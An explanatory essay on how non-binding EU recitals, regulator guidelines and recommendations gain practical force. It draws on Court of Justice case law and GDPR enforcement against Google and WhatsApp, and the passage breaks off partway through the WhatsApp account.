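# How non-binding recitals and guidance shape compliance in EU technology regulation

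## What recitals, guidelines and codes of practice are

In European Union law, a recital is a numbered paragraph in an act's preamble that gives reasons for the articles that follow. The articles and any annexes, which lawyers call the operative provisions, create rights and duties. Recitals have no binding force of their own. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, has 99 articles and 173 recitals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has 113 articles and 180 recitals.

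Once a law is in place, regulators publish guidelines on how they interpret it, and experts, officials or companies draw up codes of practice that firms may choose to join. Such guidelines and codes, along with opinions and recommendations, are usually called soft law. They are not binding, but they can have practical or indirect legal effects. A company that disregards a guideline breaks no law, but it may still lose a case or pay a fine because a judge or regulator interprets the binding article as the guideline suggested. Technology laws leave a lot of room for such guidance because their articles use broad terms, such as "unambiguous" consent and "appropriate" security measures, that somebody has to turn into instructions for a web designer or an engineer.

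### One rule on consent, in three layers

Websites often rely on visitors' consent to process their personal data. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent, and *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, divides the definition into four requirements: consent must be freely given, specific, informed and expressed through an unambiguous act by the person. The definition says this act can be a statement or a "clear affirmative action", but does not mention tick boxes.

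Recital 32 of the GDPR gives ticking a box on a website as an example of a valid way to consent, and then continues: "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." A reader could infer this from Article 4(11) alone, since it requires a clear affirmative action and somebody who leaves a box as they found it has arguably taken no action. But the article does not mention pre-ticked boxes, so without the recital a company with one on its sign-up page could have argued that leaving it ticked counted as consent.

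The guideline came from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that issued guidance until May 2018. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR bans pre-ticked boxes* (2018), the Working Party took "free" to mean that people have actual choice and control. If a company bundled consent into contract terms that the customer could not negotiate, the Working Party presumed that the consent was not freely given. Article 7(4) of the GDPR is milder. It requires that "utmost account" be taken of such bundling when assessing whether consent was free, but it does not create a presumption. The language of presumption appears in Recital 43, and the Working Party built on it.

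The Law Society's headline credits the ban on pre-ticked boxes to the GDPR as a whole, although only a recital mentions them. The law firm Bird & Bird's guide to the GDPR is more careful, saying that recital 32 "suggests" what unambiguous consent may look like. Helbing's commentary lists as a key point that pre-ticked boxes "do not suffice" and cites only recital 32, which says "should not". In this instance the headline and the commentary were right about the outcome, because the Court of Justice rejected pre-ticked boxes in 2019.

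### Who writes each text, and who votes on it

| Text | Who writes it | Who votes on it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article of a regulation | Commission officials draft it; the European Parliament and the Council amend it | Parliament and Council | Everyone within its scope, in every member state |
| Recital | The same people, in the same procedure | Parliament and Council, together with the articles | Nobody by itself |
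| Data protection guideline | The Working Party until May 2018, the European Data Protection Board since | The national data protection authorities | Nobody directly |
| Commission guideline | Commission officials | The Commission | No company directly |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, whom the Commission's AI Office convened | No legislature; each company decides whether to sign | Nobody by law; signatories make a voluntary commitment |

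A regulation applies directly across the EU. Krommendijk and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *How to read EU legislation?* explains that a directive instead binds each member state to a result and leaves the state to choose the form and methods.

Neither recitals nor guidelines are binding, but different bodies adopt them. The Parliament and the Council adopted recital 32 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) in the same act as Article 4(11), whereas no legislature voted on the Working Party's guidance. A company that contests a guideline can therefore argue that the regulators went further than the legislature did. That argument is harder to make against a recital.

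Drafting is less orderly than the table suggests. William Robinson, who used to coordinate work on the quality of legislation in the Commission's Legal Service, writes in *Making EU Legislation Clearer* (2014) that the Commission has no central drafting office. Specialists in the department responsible for the policy write the first version. Most of them are not lawyers, and most work in a language that is not their own. The proposal then goes to a committee of the Parliament and to a working group of national experts in the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The three institutions negotiate over a single language version, and lawyer-linguists make sure that all 24 official language versions have the same legal effect. Robinson also suggests that the specialists may not see much need for a clear act because the Commission will publish guidance to explain it, in which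 case the expected guidance affects how the act is drafted.

### Why negotiators put disputed matter in recitals

EU institutions have to give reasons for their acts. According to the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for legislative drafters, these reasons allow anyone concerned to see how the institution used its powers, the parties to a dispute to defend their interests, and the Court to review the act. Recitals serve those purposes and, formally, few others. Under Guideline 10, they "shall not contain normative provisions or political exhortations". They must use non-mandatory language that nobody could confuse with the articles, and drafters should leave out recitals that merely paraphrase an article.

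Recital 32 of the GDPR follows these rules poorly. Its opening largely repeats Article 4(11). Its sentence on pre-ticked boxes sets a rule about what counts as consent, using "should" where an article would use "shall". Only the word "therefore" makes that sentence look like a reason.

In *Mapping Recitals to Normative Provisions in EU Legislation to Assist Legal Interpretation*, Humphreys, Santos and colleagues analysed recitals from three EU laws, on copyright, air passengers' rights and data protection (the directive that the GDPR replaced). Many of these recitals had two parts, a justification and then a short "norm-like element". Recitals and articles shared enough wording that a program comparing only vocabulary found 24 of the 31 links between them that a researcher had identified by hand in the copyright directive, though it also proposed 66 that were wrong.

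EU air travel rules show how much a recital can influence the interpretation of an article. An airline owes no compensation for a cancelled flight if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the cancellation and it could not have avoided them. No article defines the phrase, but the recitals list examples such as political instability, dangerous weather, security risks and strikes. The Court of Justice has used that list to decide when airlines need not pay.

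Nobody can enforce the drafting rules against the legislature, because they are soft law too. The *Joint Practical Guide* grew out of a 1998 agreement between the three institutions that set out 22 drafting guidelines, which Robinson notes are not binding. One adviser to the Court thought it fair to presume that the institutions follow them. The Court itself had held that an earlier set, from 1993, placed "no obligation on the institutions". The European Union's *Joint Handbook for the Presentation and Drafting of Acts* (2023), which supplements the guide with standard wording, carries a similar disclaimer that it does not bind the political bodies that make the law, because administrative staff wrote it.

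Those bodies have their own reasons to use the recitals. Piris (2005), who then headed the Council's Legal Service, calls EU law "a negotiated law" in *The Legal Orders of the European Community and of the Member States*. He reports that negotiators quite often complain that a text is too clear, and that the choice is then between a less clear text and no text. He also cites a 2003 study for the British Foreign Office in which Robin Bellis criticised lawmakers for filling recitals with things other than reasons, until recitals became "almost a third kind of law-making".

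The legislative procedure also encourages negotiators to put contested material in recitals. Robinson (2014) points out in *EU Legislation* that anyone who wants to change a Commission proposal must put forward an amendment to a specific part of the text. A negotiator who has lost the argument over an article can still propose wording for the preamble. When the Parliament and the Council cannot agree, Krommendijk and Zuiderveen Borgesius write, they sometimes address the controversial issue only in the recitals. Both sides can defend this compromise at home, since the wording appears in the legislation but is not binding. The GDPR's best-known example is the right to an explanation of an automated decision, which the legislature included in recital 71 but not in the articles.

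Some norm-like recitals fill a gap in the law rather than reflect a dispute over it. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, gives way to sector-specific EU laws that are at least as strict. *A NIS2 pan-European registry for identifying and classifying essential and important entities* (2025) observes that readers have to go to recital 28 to learn that DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, is one of those laws. A bank's compliance officer could hardly ignore that recital, even though it is not binding.

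*Has Complexity of EU Law Increased?*, a study of about 1,700 directives and regulations from 1990 to 2024, found that the number of recitals had grown, though not steadily. A company therefore has more non-binding text to read with each new law. The number of articles grew as well, so the increase is not evidence that norms have moved from articles into recitals.

Guidelines and codes have been studied less. *Drafting EU Soft Law Instruments as Persuasive Governance Tools* notes that their drafting has received little attention so far, although they are widely used and influential.

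### The courts and regulators who use it

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the final authority on what EU law means. Most questions in this field reach it from national courts, which can (and sometimes must) pause a case and ask for a preliminary ruling. The Court answers the question about EU law, and the national court then decides the dispute on its facts. In *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019), the case on pre-ticked boxes, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided to request a ruling in October 2017 and received it on 1 October 2019. During those two years, companies had recital 32 and regulators' guidance but no ruling from the Court.

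Before the Court gives judgment, an advocate general, a member of the Court who does not sit as a judge in the case, often publishes an opinion that advises the judges but does not bind them. These opinions can be blunter than judgments usually are. In a case about television advertising, Advocate General Francis Jacobs concluded that the provision at issue was open to two conflicting readings and was "perhaps deliberately ambiguous".

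The General Court hears most actions for annulment, in which a company or another party asks the EU courts to strike down an act of an EU body. Its judgments can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law.

According to the official notes to the United Kingdom's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, a court reading EU legislation ordinarily starts with the words and usually stops there if they are clear. If they are ambiguous, it looks for the law's purpose in the recitals, among other sources. Court of Justice case law, starting in 1989, determines how far recitals can influence the interpretation.

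Most companies deal with a regulator long before they deal with a court. Under the GDPR, that regulator is a supervisory authority, such as France's CNIL or Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which can investigate a company and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The heads of these authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, and adopt its guidelines by majority vote. The people who write the guidance on consent therefore also run the authorities that penalise companies for invalid consent. Unlike the Working Party, the EDPB can also issue binding decisions to settle disagreements between national authorities over cross-border cases.

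The AI Act gives the European Commission a larger role. The Commission proposed the law, issues guidelines on it, and supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' systems. The Commission's AI Office does this supervision and convened the experts who wrote the code of practice for those providers.

### Five routes from non-binding text to practical force

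1. A court uses the text to interpret an article, as the Court of Justice did with the recitals on cancelled flights.
2. The body that issued the text must follow it, or give reasons when it does not.
3. A regulator uses the text as its checklist when it examines a company.
4. A company's adherence to the text counts as evidence that it complied with the law, or affects the size of a fine.
5. Companies copy the text to avoid a dispute, and no court ever finds out whether the law required it.

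## What the Court of Justice allowed non-binding text to do, 1989 to 2021

The Court of Justice worked out its rules on recitals in disputes about beef, cattle breeding and cheese. Farm regulations attached detailed conditions to payments, so traders and officials could have money at stake over a single sentence, sometimes one in the preamble.

### Beef, cattle and cheese

In the 1970s the European Community paid traders to put beef into private storage. A general regulation of 1968 limited the aid to meat from animals slaughtered no more than six days before storage. Three later regulations, each for a temporary aid programme, extended the limit to ten days. A fourth, from 1976, had no such extension in its articles, but its German version repeated word for word the earlier regulations' recital that it was appropriate to adapt some of the 1968 conditions, including the time between slaughter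 and storage. Casa, a German meat dealer, stored some of its beef after the sixth day, and the German agency demanded back the aid for that beef.

The agency won in *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), where the Court of Justice held that the ten-day limits had lapsed with the temporary regulations and that the six-day rule applied again. The judges wrote that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". They also noted that the recital did not appear in any other language version, but did not discuss whether a German company could fairly rely on the German text.

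Nine years later, the Court of Justice decided *Criminal proceedings against Gunnar Nilsson, Per Olov Hagelgren and Solweig Arrborn* (1998), the case that lawyers still cite most often for the status of recitals. Hagelgren bought semen from Belgian Blue bulls in Belgium and passed it to Nilsson, and Arrborn used it to inseminate four of Nilsson's cows. None of the three had the authorisation that Swedish law required. Sweden also prohibited breeding likely to make animals suffer, and prosecutors charged all three under that rule too. Belgian Blues carry a gene for excessive muscle growth, and their calves often have to be delivered by Caesarean section.

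The defendants relied on an article of a 1987 directive under which a member state could not "prohibit, restrict or impede" the use of semen from bulls that another member state had accepted on the basis of EU-prescribed tests. Belgium had accepted these bulls. But according to one of the directive's recitals, breeders must avoid "any impairment of the pedigree" and male breeding animals must be free from hereditary defects. The district court in Helsingborg asked whether that recital allowed Sweden to make exceptions to the article for bulls that met its conditions.

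The Court of Justice first found that, under the article alone, Sweden could not ban the semen. EU law had fully harmonised the breeding conditions for trade in bovine semen. The traits that worried Sweden were genetic, so the Belgian assessment must already have covered them, and only the official bodies in the state that had accepted the bulls for breeding could decide what counted as a genetic defect.

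Only after that did the judges turn to the recital, and they gave two answers. The first was a general rule: a preamble has "no binding legal force", and nobody can use it as a ground for derogating from the actual provisions of the act. The second was that this recital did not conflict with the article anyway, because the testing system was itself the means of keeping defects out of the breed. Either answer would have disposed of the Swedish argument. The sentence for which *Nilsson* is famous was therefore not strictly needed to decide it. (The defendants did not win on everything. Sweden could still require authorisation for insemination, provided that its sole purpose was to check that people were qualified to do the work.)

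The cheese case added a further limit. In January 1990 Deutsches Milch-Kontor exported cheese to Yugoslavia, declared it as Gouda and received an export refund. Five years later German customs sought repayment, arguing that the cheese was meant for processing and was not commercial Gouda. A recital seemed to support them, because it described the refund as calculated for cheese "intended for direct consumption". The Commission argued that the recital as a whole was meant to keep rinds, waste and very cheap cheese out of the scheme.

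In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court of Justice repeated the *Nilsson* rule without choosing between these readings. It added that a preamble cannot justify interpreting provisions "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". Processing cheese qualified for the refund if its type and composition matched one of the product codes in the regulation's annex, and the Court left the German court to check whether it did.

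### The working test

A court usually turns to the recitals only when an article's wording is unclear, and a recital may then help it choose between readings. Under these judgments, a recital may not create a rule that the articles lack (*Casa*), excuse a departure from an article (*Nilsson*) or support a reading that clearly contradicts the article's words (*Deutsches Milch-Kontor*). The GDPR's recital on pre-ticked boxes stays within these limits because it narrows the phrase "clear affirmative action", which the article leaves open.

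The test does not systematically favour either companies or authorities. Casa lost money because it could not rely on a recital, but the same limit on customs gave Milch-Kontor a chance to keep its money.

Deciding when an article is unclear is the hard part, because wording that had looked plain may seem ambiguous once judges have read the recitals. The word "clearly" in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* gives judges further latitude, since a reading can strain an article's wording without clearly contradicting it.

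Scholars disagree about how well the Court keeps to its own test. Klimas and Vaičiukaitė (2008), in *The Law of Recitals in European Community Legislation*, describe the case law as a fairly orderly set of rules. On their account, a recital can widen the scope of an ambiguous provision but cannot restrict an unambiguous one, although it can help determine the kind of provision at issue, which can have a restrictive effect. Den Heijer, van Os van den Abeelen and Maslyka (2019), in *On the Use and Misuse of Recitals in European Union Law*, find the Court's use of recitals inconsistent.

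Two judgments on air passengers' rights support the critics. Both concern recital 15 of the 2004 regulation, which mentions long delays in connection with "extraordinary circumstances". In *IATA and ELFAA* (2006), the Court acknowledged that the recitals gave the impression that such circumstances released airlines from all their obligations. But it refused to let the recitals override the articles, which gave delayed passengers a right to care and assistance without that exception. In *Sturgeon* (2009), passengers sought compensation for long delays, although the articles provided it only for cancellations and denied boarding. This time the Court inferred from recital 15 that the legislature had also linked long delays to compensation, and it granted that right to passengers who arrived three or more hours late.

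The recital in *Sturgeon* helped to produce a right that a reader of the articles would not have found, which is hard to reconcile with *Casa*. One can defend the judgment because the Court also relied on equal treatment, since a passenger who arrives hours late loses the same time whether the airline calls the flight delayed or cancelled. The test seems reliable when a recital contradicts a clear article, but it is a poor guide to what the Court will do when the articles do not address a point.

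### What national courts owe to a recommendation

Recitals are part of a binding act, whereas a recommendation stands alone and has no binding force under the Treaty. The leading case on the legal effect of recommendations is the Court of Justice's *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989). Grimaldi, an Italian who had worked in Belgium from 1953 to 1980, had a hand disease that he attributed to the vibration of a pneumatic drill. The Belgian fund for occupational diseases refused to recognise the disease because it was not on the national list. A court-appointed expert thought it could fall under a condition on the European list, which the Commission had recommended to member states in 1962.

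The labour tribunal in Brussels asked whether, after more than 25 years, that list had acquired direct effect, so that a worker could rely on it in court. The Court of Justice held that it had not, because a genuine recommendation creates no rights for individuals, however long a government ignores it. Recommendations still have some legal effect, since national courts "are bound to take them into consideration" when deciding disputes. *Grimaldi* mentions in particular recommendations that clarify the national measures implementing them and recommendations designed to supplement binding EU provisions. Regulators' guidance on a technology law usually supplements binding provisions in this way, although *Grimaldi* concerned only recommendations.

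*Grimaldi* requires national judges to "take into consideration" recommendations that bind nobody, but it does not settle what this involves. In *Belgium v Commission*, Advocate General Michal Bobek (2017) described a range of possibilities. At one end, judges would have to interpret national law in line with the recommendation, which he doubted the Court had intended. At the other, they could look at the recommendation and then disregard it. Bobek did not think a duty to give reasons for departing from it would be a compromise, because judges have to justify departures only from sources that bind them. In practice, a party can insist that the court look at the recommendation but cannot say how much weight it must receive.

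### When an institution binds itself

Guidance constrains the institution that publishes it more than the courts that read it. The Commission calculated fines for members of a district heating pipe cartel under guidelines it had adopted after the infringements. The companies argued that this was retroactive punishment. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected the argument, partly because the guidelines were, in its view, outside the legal framework for fines, which it took to consist only of the regulation that capped them at 10% of turnover.

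In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the Court of Justice held that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them. If the institution departs from those rules, a court may find that it breached equal treatment or disappointed legitimate expectations, meaning expectations that the law protects. Earlier case law on internal staff rules had already required an administration to give reasons for a departure, and the Court held that this applied with greater force to guidelines aimed at businesses. Companies could also challenge the guidelines indirectly when contesting a fine.

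The Court even accepted that such guidelines are, in principle, "law" under the European Convention on Human Rights' ban on retroactive punishment. But it still rejected the retroactivity argument, because the regulation had always allowed the Commission to raise fines within the cap, and careful businesses should have foreseen that it might.

*Dansk Rørindustri* also shows how narrow a protected expectation can be. In its leniency notice, the Commission offered lower fines to cartel members that cooperated, and it stated that companies would rely on the notice. Companies could therefore expect the promised percentage reduction, but not a particular method of calculating the fine before the reduction. Two pipe makers that had come forward earlier argued for the more favourable practice they associated with a draft of the notice. The Court rejected this because it was clear from the document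 that it was only a draft. A company that bases its compliance programme on a consultation draft of guidance has very little protection if the final version is stricter.

### A notice from Brussels and a regulator in Paris

Guidance can bind the body that issued it without binding anyone else, as a French competition case involving Expedia showed. Expedia and the French railway SNCF had created a joint online travel agency that sold train tickets. Competitors complained, and the French competition authority found a prohibited agreement and imposed fines, as France's Cour de cassation (2011) recounts in its decision to refer the case to the Court of Justice. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, Expedia replied that the parties' market shares were below the thresholds in the Commission's notice on agreements of minor importance. Under that notice, the Commission treats agreements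 between companies with small market shares as having no appreciable effect on competition.

The question was whether a national authority had to respect those thresholds. Advocate General Juliane Kokott had proposed that the notice should not bind national authorities, but that they should have to explain any departure from it. Albert Sanchez-Graells conveyed the awkwardness of this position in the title *This is not (well, yes) binding, but (maybe) you can disregard it*.

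In *Expedia* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a national authority may apply the EU ban to an agreement below the thresholds if the agreement appreciably restricts competition. The authority may take the thresholds into account but does not have to, a conclusion that the Centre for Competition Policy (2013) called neither surprising nor controversial. The Centre objected to the Court's further holding that an agreement with an anti-competitive object restricts competition appreciably by its very nature. That holding made market shares irrelevant for such agreements, and the Commission rewrote its notice in 2014 to match.

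*Expedia* seems slightly at odds with *Grimaldi*, because a national court must consider a Commission recommendation but a national authority need not consider a Commission notice. The type of document can explain the difference, since the Treaty's list of legal acts includes recommendations but not notices. For a company, this means that one regulator's guidance offers no safe harbour from another regulator, even when both enforce the same article.

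### Belgium's attempt to annul a recommendation

If soft law has legal effects, those affected have a reason to challenge it. In 2014 the Commission recommended principles for protecting consumers who gamble online. Belgium considered the text a hidden directive that the Commission had no power to adopt, and asked the General Court to annul it. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly excludes recommendations from such actions. The General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible, and Belgium appealed.

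Bobek advised the Court of Justice to let Belgium sue. He pointed out that in 1971 the Court had allowed challenges to all measures "intended to have legal effects". Later judgments added the word "binding" without much discussion, which excluded most soft law. The test had also become circular when applied to recommendations. The Commission chooses a recommendation because it does not intend to bind anyone, and the courts then treat that choice as proof that it did not intend to.

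He proposed asking whether a reasonable addressee would conclude that it was expected to do something, and would probably change its behaviour. He would first examine whether the text looked like finished legislation, then how precise its demands were and whether it had indirect means of enforcement, such as reporting duties or publicity about those who fall short. He would also consider whether the issuing institution could punish the same addressees in the same or a related field. He illustrated the importance of who is asking with an invitation to send comments by noon on Friday, which is a command from one's boss but quite possibly a joke from one's partner.

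The gambling recommendation did badly on this test. Bobek thought a reader might take it for a directive if its title were removed. The recommendation had 30 recitals and 12 numbered sections, and the Commission had published it in the part of the Official Journal meant for legislation. It specified what information an operator should display on the landing page of its website. It also invited governments to appoint regulators, collect annual data and notify the Commission of their measures by a fixed date.

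He acknowledged the opposing arguments. The Treaty has explicitly excluded recommendations since 1957, and the law is predictable when an act's label matches its legal effect. If anyone could sue over a recommendation, the Commission might also stop using recommendations to try out ideas before legislating. But if the Court preferred that approach, he wanted it to accept the consequences. It would have to abandon the *Grimaldi* duty and leave national courts free to ignore recommendations. It would also have to rule out using a recommendation to give content to a vague legal term and then enforcing that content against somebody.

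In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice adopted neither solution and left *Grimaldi* in place. It held that the Treaty gives institutions a power "to exhort and to persuade" that is separate from the power to bind, and that a text without binding legal effects is not open to annulment. The exception is a document that is a recommendation in name only, which a court must identify from its content, its context and the powers of its author. The Court found the recommendation in this case genuine because its wording was mostly non-mandatory and it expressly left member states' right to regulate gambling untouched. Belgium had argued that the Dutch and German versions were more imperative, but no language version can override the others.

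The Court noted that Article 267 of the Treaty offers another route to court, since it allows the Court to rule on the validity of all acts of the EU institutions, including recommendations, at the request of a national court. Bobek was sceptical that this would help a government, because it would first have to implement a recommendation it opposed and then find someone to challenge that implementation in its own courts. He also knew of no case in which a national court had asked about a recommendation's validity.

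### The route through national courts

*BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka* (2021) followed the collapse of a Bulgarian bank in 2014. A depositor sought damages for delayed access to guaranteed savings, relying on a recommendation in which the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking agency, had found that the Bulgarian authorities were breaching EU law. The Court held that the national court had to take the recommendation into consideration and that injured depositors could rely on it, although the EBA had not addressed it to them. It also declared the recommendation partly invalid, because the EBA had treated the central bank's decision to place the bank under special supervision as a formal finding that deposits were unavailable, when the directive on deposit guarantees required a separate finding.

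*FBF v ACPR*, decided in July 2021, extended the same approach to guidelines. In 2016 the EBA had issued guidelines on how banks should design and oversee their retail products. National supervisors had to make every effort to comply, or explain why they would not. The French supervisor, the ACPR, published a notice that it would comply. The French banking federation, the FBF, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the notice. The Conseil d'État then asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines themselves were valid.

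The Court of Justice confirmed that the federation could not have brought an action for annulment against the guidelines, because they had no binding legal effects. The Court could still review them at the national court's request, and the federation did not need to show that they concerned it directly and individually, as a private party suing in Luxembourg often must. The Court held that it must strictly review whether the EBA had stayed within the powers the legislature gave it. It found that the EBA had done so, and upheld the guidelines more than five years after their publication.

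This route depends heavily on national procedure. The federation could sue because the French supervisor had published a notice and because the Conseil d'État had begun in 2016 to review soft law that significantly influences behaviour. In a country whose courts do not accept such cases, a company may have to disregard the guidance, wait for a regulator to act against it, and then challenge the guidance's validity in its defence.

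## How data protection guidance became the standard regulators enforced, 1997 to 2021

Data protection guidance initially had less legal backing than the EBA's banking guidelines. The 1995 Data Protection Directive created the Article 29 Working Party, an independent advisory body made up of representatives of the national authorities, the Commission and the EU institutions' own data protection authority. The Working Party could advise the Commission, examine whether member states applied the directive uniformly, comment on codes of conduct and make recommendations on its own initiative. It could not fine a company or overrule a national authority.

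The Article 29 Working Party adopted its first recommendation, on data protection and the media, in February 1997. In a 2007 opinion on the directive's definition of personal data, "any information relating to" an identifiable person, it concluded that information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its result. A taxi company's location records for its cars are therefore also data about the drivers if the records affect how the company treats them. The Court of Justice applied almost the same test in *Nowak* (2017), where it held that a candidate's exam answers are personal data.

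In its 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the Working Party asked whether somebody could still single out a person in a dataset, link two records about the same person, or infer something about them. It described proper anonymisation as irreversible, so a company could fall short of the opinion while satisfying the more forgiving Recital 26 of the directive, which covered only the means "likely reasonably to be used" to identify someone.

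### New guidelines for a new regulation

Before the GDPR began to apply, the Working Party wrote guidelines explaining how to apply its broad terms. Article 35, for example, requires a company to assess the impact of its processing in advance if that processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people. The Working Party listed nine signs of high risk, such as systematic monitoring and large-scale processing, and advised that processing with two of them would usually need an assessment. It also spelled out what "informed" means in the definition of consent. Recital 42 mentions two things a person should know before consenting: who the company is and why it wants the data. Under the consent guidelines, a person should know at least six, including the types of data and the right to withdraw. Other guidelines covered fines and automated decisions.

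The Article 29 Working Party invited comments on its draft guidelines on consent and transparency until 23 January 2018, according to the National Law Review's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guideline WP260 on Transparency under the GDPR* (2018). The final version of the *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), known as WP260, is dated 11 April 2018. The Working Party expected companies to revisit all their privacy notices by the time the GDPR applied, about six weeks later.

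The EDPB replaced the Working Party on 25 May 2018 and, at its first meeting, endorsed 16 of the Working Party's GDPR documents instead of writing its own. The Working Party's opinions on personal data and anonymisation, which interpreted the old directive, were not endorsed, but authorities kept using them. Regulators hardly distinguished between the two bodies after that. CNIL's Google decision, for example, attributed guidelines from April 2017 to the EDPB, which was created a year later.

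### What the transparency guidelines added

The GDPR does not define transparency. Article 12 governs how a company must communicate. Article 13 lists what it must disclose when it collects data from the person, and Article 14 lists what it must disclose when it gets the data elsewhere. The guidelines give nearly every phrase a more concrete meaning.

| Wording of the GDPR | What the Working Party added |
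|---|---|
| "Concise" and "transparent" (Article 12(1)) | Use a layered notice online, keep it separate from contract terms, and also offer the full text in one place |
| "Intelligible" (Article 12(1)) | An average member of the intended audience should understand it; user panels can test this |
| "Easily accessible" (Article 12(1)) | Link to the notice from every page of a website; in an app, one way to comply is to keep it within "two taps" |
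| "Clear and plain language" (Article 12(1)) | Avoid "may", "might", "some", "often" and "possible", or be able to justify them |
| The purposes of the processing (Article 13(1)(c)) | "We may use your personal data to develop new services" is not clear enough |
| The legitimate interests pursued (Article 13(1)(d)) | Identify the specific interest |
| The recipients or categories of recipients (Article 13(1)(e)) | Normally, name the recipients |

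A layered notice has a short first screen that leads to more detailed pages, so readers can go straight to the part they want. The Working Party recommended this format to address the tension between Article 12's requirement of brevity and the long list of facts required by Article 13. CIPL (2018), a privacy think tank, welcomed it in the consultation as a way to reconcile user-friendly notices with full legal disclosure.

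The Working Party only "recommends" layered notices but is firmer about vague language. A company that uses words like "may" or "might" should be able to show why it could not avoid them and why the vagueness does not make the processing unfair. This expectation rests on Article 5(2), which makes companies responsible for demonstrating their compliance, so in practice whoever drafts the notice has to justify each use of such words.

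Sometimes, however, "may" is the accurate word, because what a service collects depends on the features a person switches on. The guidelines allow for this, but their examples of good practice are all simple cases, such as a shop that keeps a customer's purchase history to suggest other products. These examples are much less helpful to a company with twenty connected services.

The guidelines also rely on the recitals. Recital 39 provides that people should be aware of the risks of processing. The Working Party concluded from this and the principle of fairness that, for complex or unexpected processing, a company should separately spell out the most important consequences for the person. Article 13 contains no such general requirement, and its nearest equivalent, on the consequences of automated decisions, is much narrower.

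### Google: the company cites the guidelines first

Within days of the GDPR taking effect, the associations None Of Your Business and La Quadrature du Net complained to CNIL about Google on behalf of 9,974 people. CNIL went through the steps a user takes to create a Google account while setting up an Android phone. On 21 January 2019 it fined Google €50 million for poor transparency and personalising advertising without valid consent.

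According to CNIL's *Délibération n°SAN-2019-001 du 21 janvier 2019* (2019), Google relied on the guidelines, arguing that its short document on privacy and terms was a first layer of the kind WP260 described and that the legal basis for the processing did not have to appear there. CNIL's reasons do not include any argument from Google that the guidelines were not binding.

CNIL agreed that an exhaustive first layer would be counterproductive, but it objected to how hard the remaining information was to find. Finding out how Google personalised advertising took five actions, and finding out about location tracking took six. Information on how long Google kept data was four clicks away, under the heading "Export and delete your information", where few people would think to look.

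How much of the decision depends on the guidelines varies from finding to finding:

- On accessibility, CNIL wrote that the guidelines shed light on Article 12, and quoted the passage on letting people determine in advance what the processing will involve. But the count of clicks would support a breach of "easily accessible" without any guideline.
- On clarity, it cited only the GDPR. It found Google's stated purposes too generic for processing on this scale, and too vague a sentence explaining that what Google collected depended on how people used its services and managed their settings.
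- On retention, Article 13(2)(a) was enough, because for one category of data Google gave neither a period nor the criteria for setting one.
- On consent, CNIL used all the layers at once. It took the definition from Article 4(11), the rejection of pre-ticked boxes from recital 32 and the need for separate consents from recital 43, and then added that the guidelines "corroborated" its analysis.

The consent finding against Google came in January 2019, eight months before the Court of Justice ruled on pre-ticked boxes, so the regulator relied more on the recital and the guidelines than it would have needed to a year later. Google's setting for personalised advertising was ticked by default and was behind a "More options" link, so users who never opened the link accepted everything at once.

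Google argued that its consent screen followed CNIL's own 2013 recommendation on cookies, an argument similar to the one the pipe makers had made in *Dansk Rørindustri*. CNIL replied that the recommendation was irrelevant because it concerned separate rules on cookies.

Google then appealed to the Conseil d'État, which upheld the fine on 19 June 2020 (Council of State, 2020). The court also rejected the argument from the 2013 recommendation, but for a different reason, which was that the recommendation was based on the old directive. A company that had designed its screens around published guidance therefore had no protection once the underlying law changed, even though that guidance was still CNIL's most recent on cookies when it carried out its inspection.

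The court noted Google's claim to have followed the EDPB's recommendations, then decided the case on Articles 12 and 13 without relying on WP260 or any other guideline. Yet it held that "it is clear from these provisions" that users must be able to determine the scope and consequences of processing in advance, so that they are not surprised later. That sentence appears in neither article, but it closely follows paragraph 10 of WP260. The judges may have taken it from there, since CNIL had quoted the passage at length, or they may have reached it independently. Either way, the Working Party's interpretation now had a court's authority, and arguing that guidelines are not binding would no longer have worked against it in France.

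The court also held that CNIL did not have to tell Google which measures would bring it into compliance. The guidelines are the closest thing such a company has to instructions, although Google's experience suggests that following their general structure is not enough.

### WhatsApp: a guideline inside a binding decision

The Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into WhatsApp's transparency in December 2018. It led the case because WhatsApp's European base was in Dublin, and the GDPR required it to share its draft decision with the other authorities concerned. It did so on 24 December 2020. Eight objected, no compromise satisfied them all, and the case went to the EDPB for a binding decision.

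Most of the findings in the Data Protection Commission's *WhatsApp Ireland Ltd August 2021* (2021) were not in dispute. Its contents page shows that, for most items in Article 13, the Commissioner, Helen Dixon, examined what information WhatsApp had provided in its notice to users and then how it had provided it. Article 13 lists the information required, while Article 12 governs how it must be presented, which is where the guidelines add most. The Journal (2021), an Irish news site, reported that she measured the notice against the guidelines and criticised its qualifying language.

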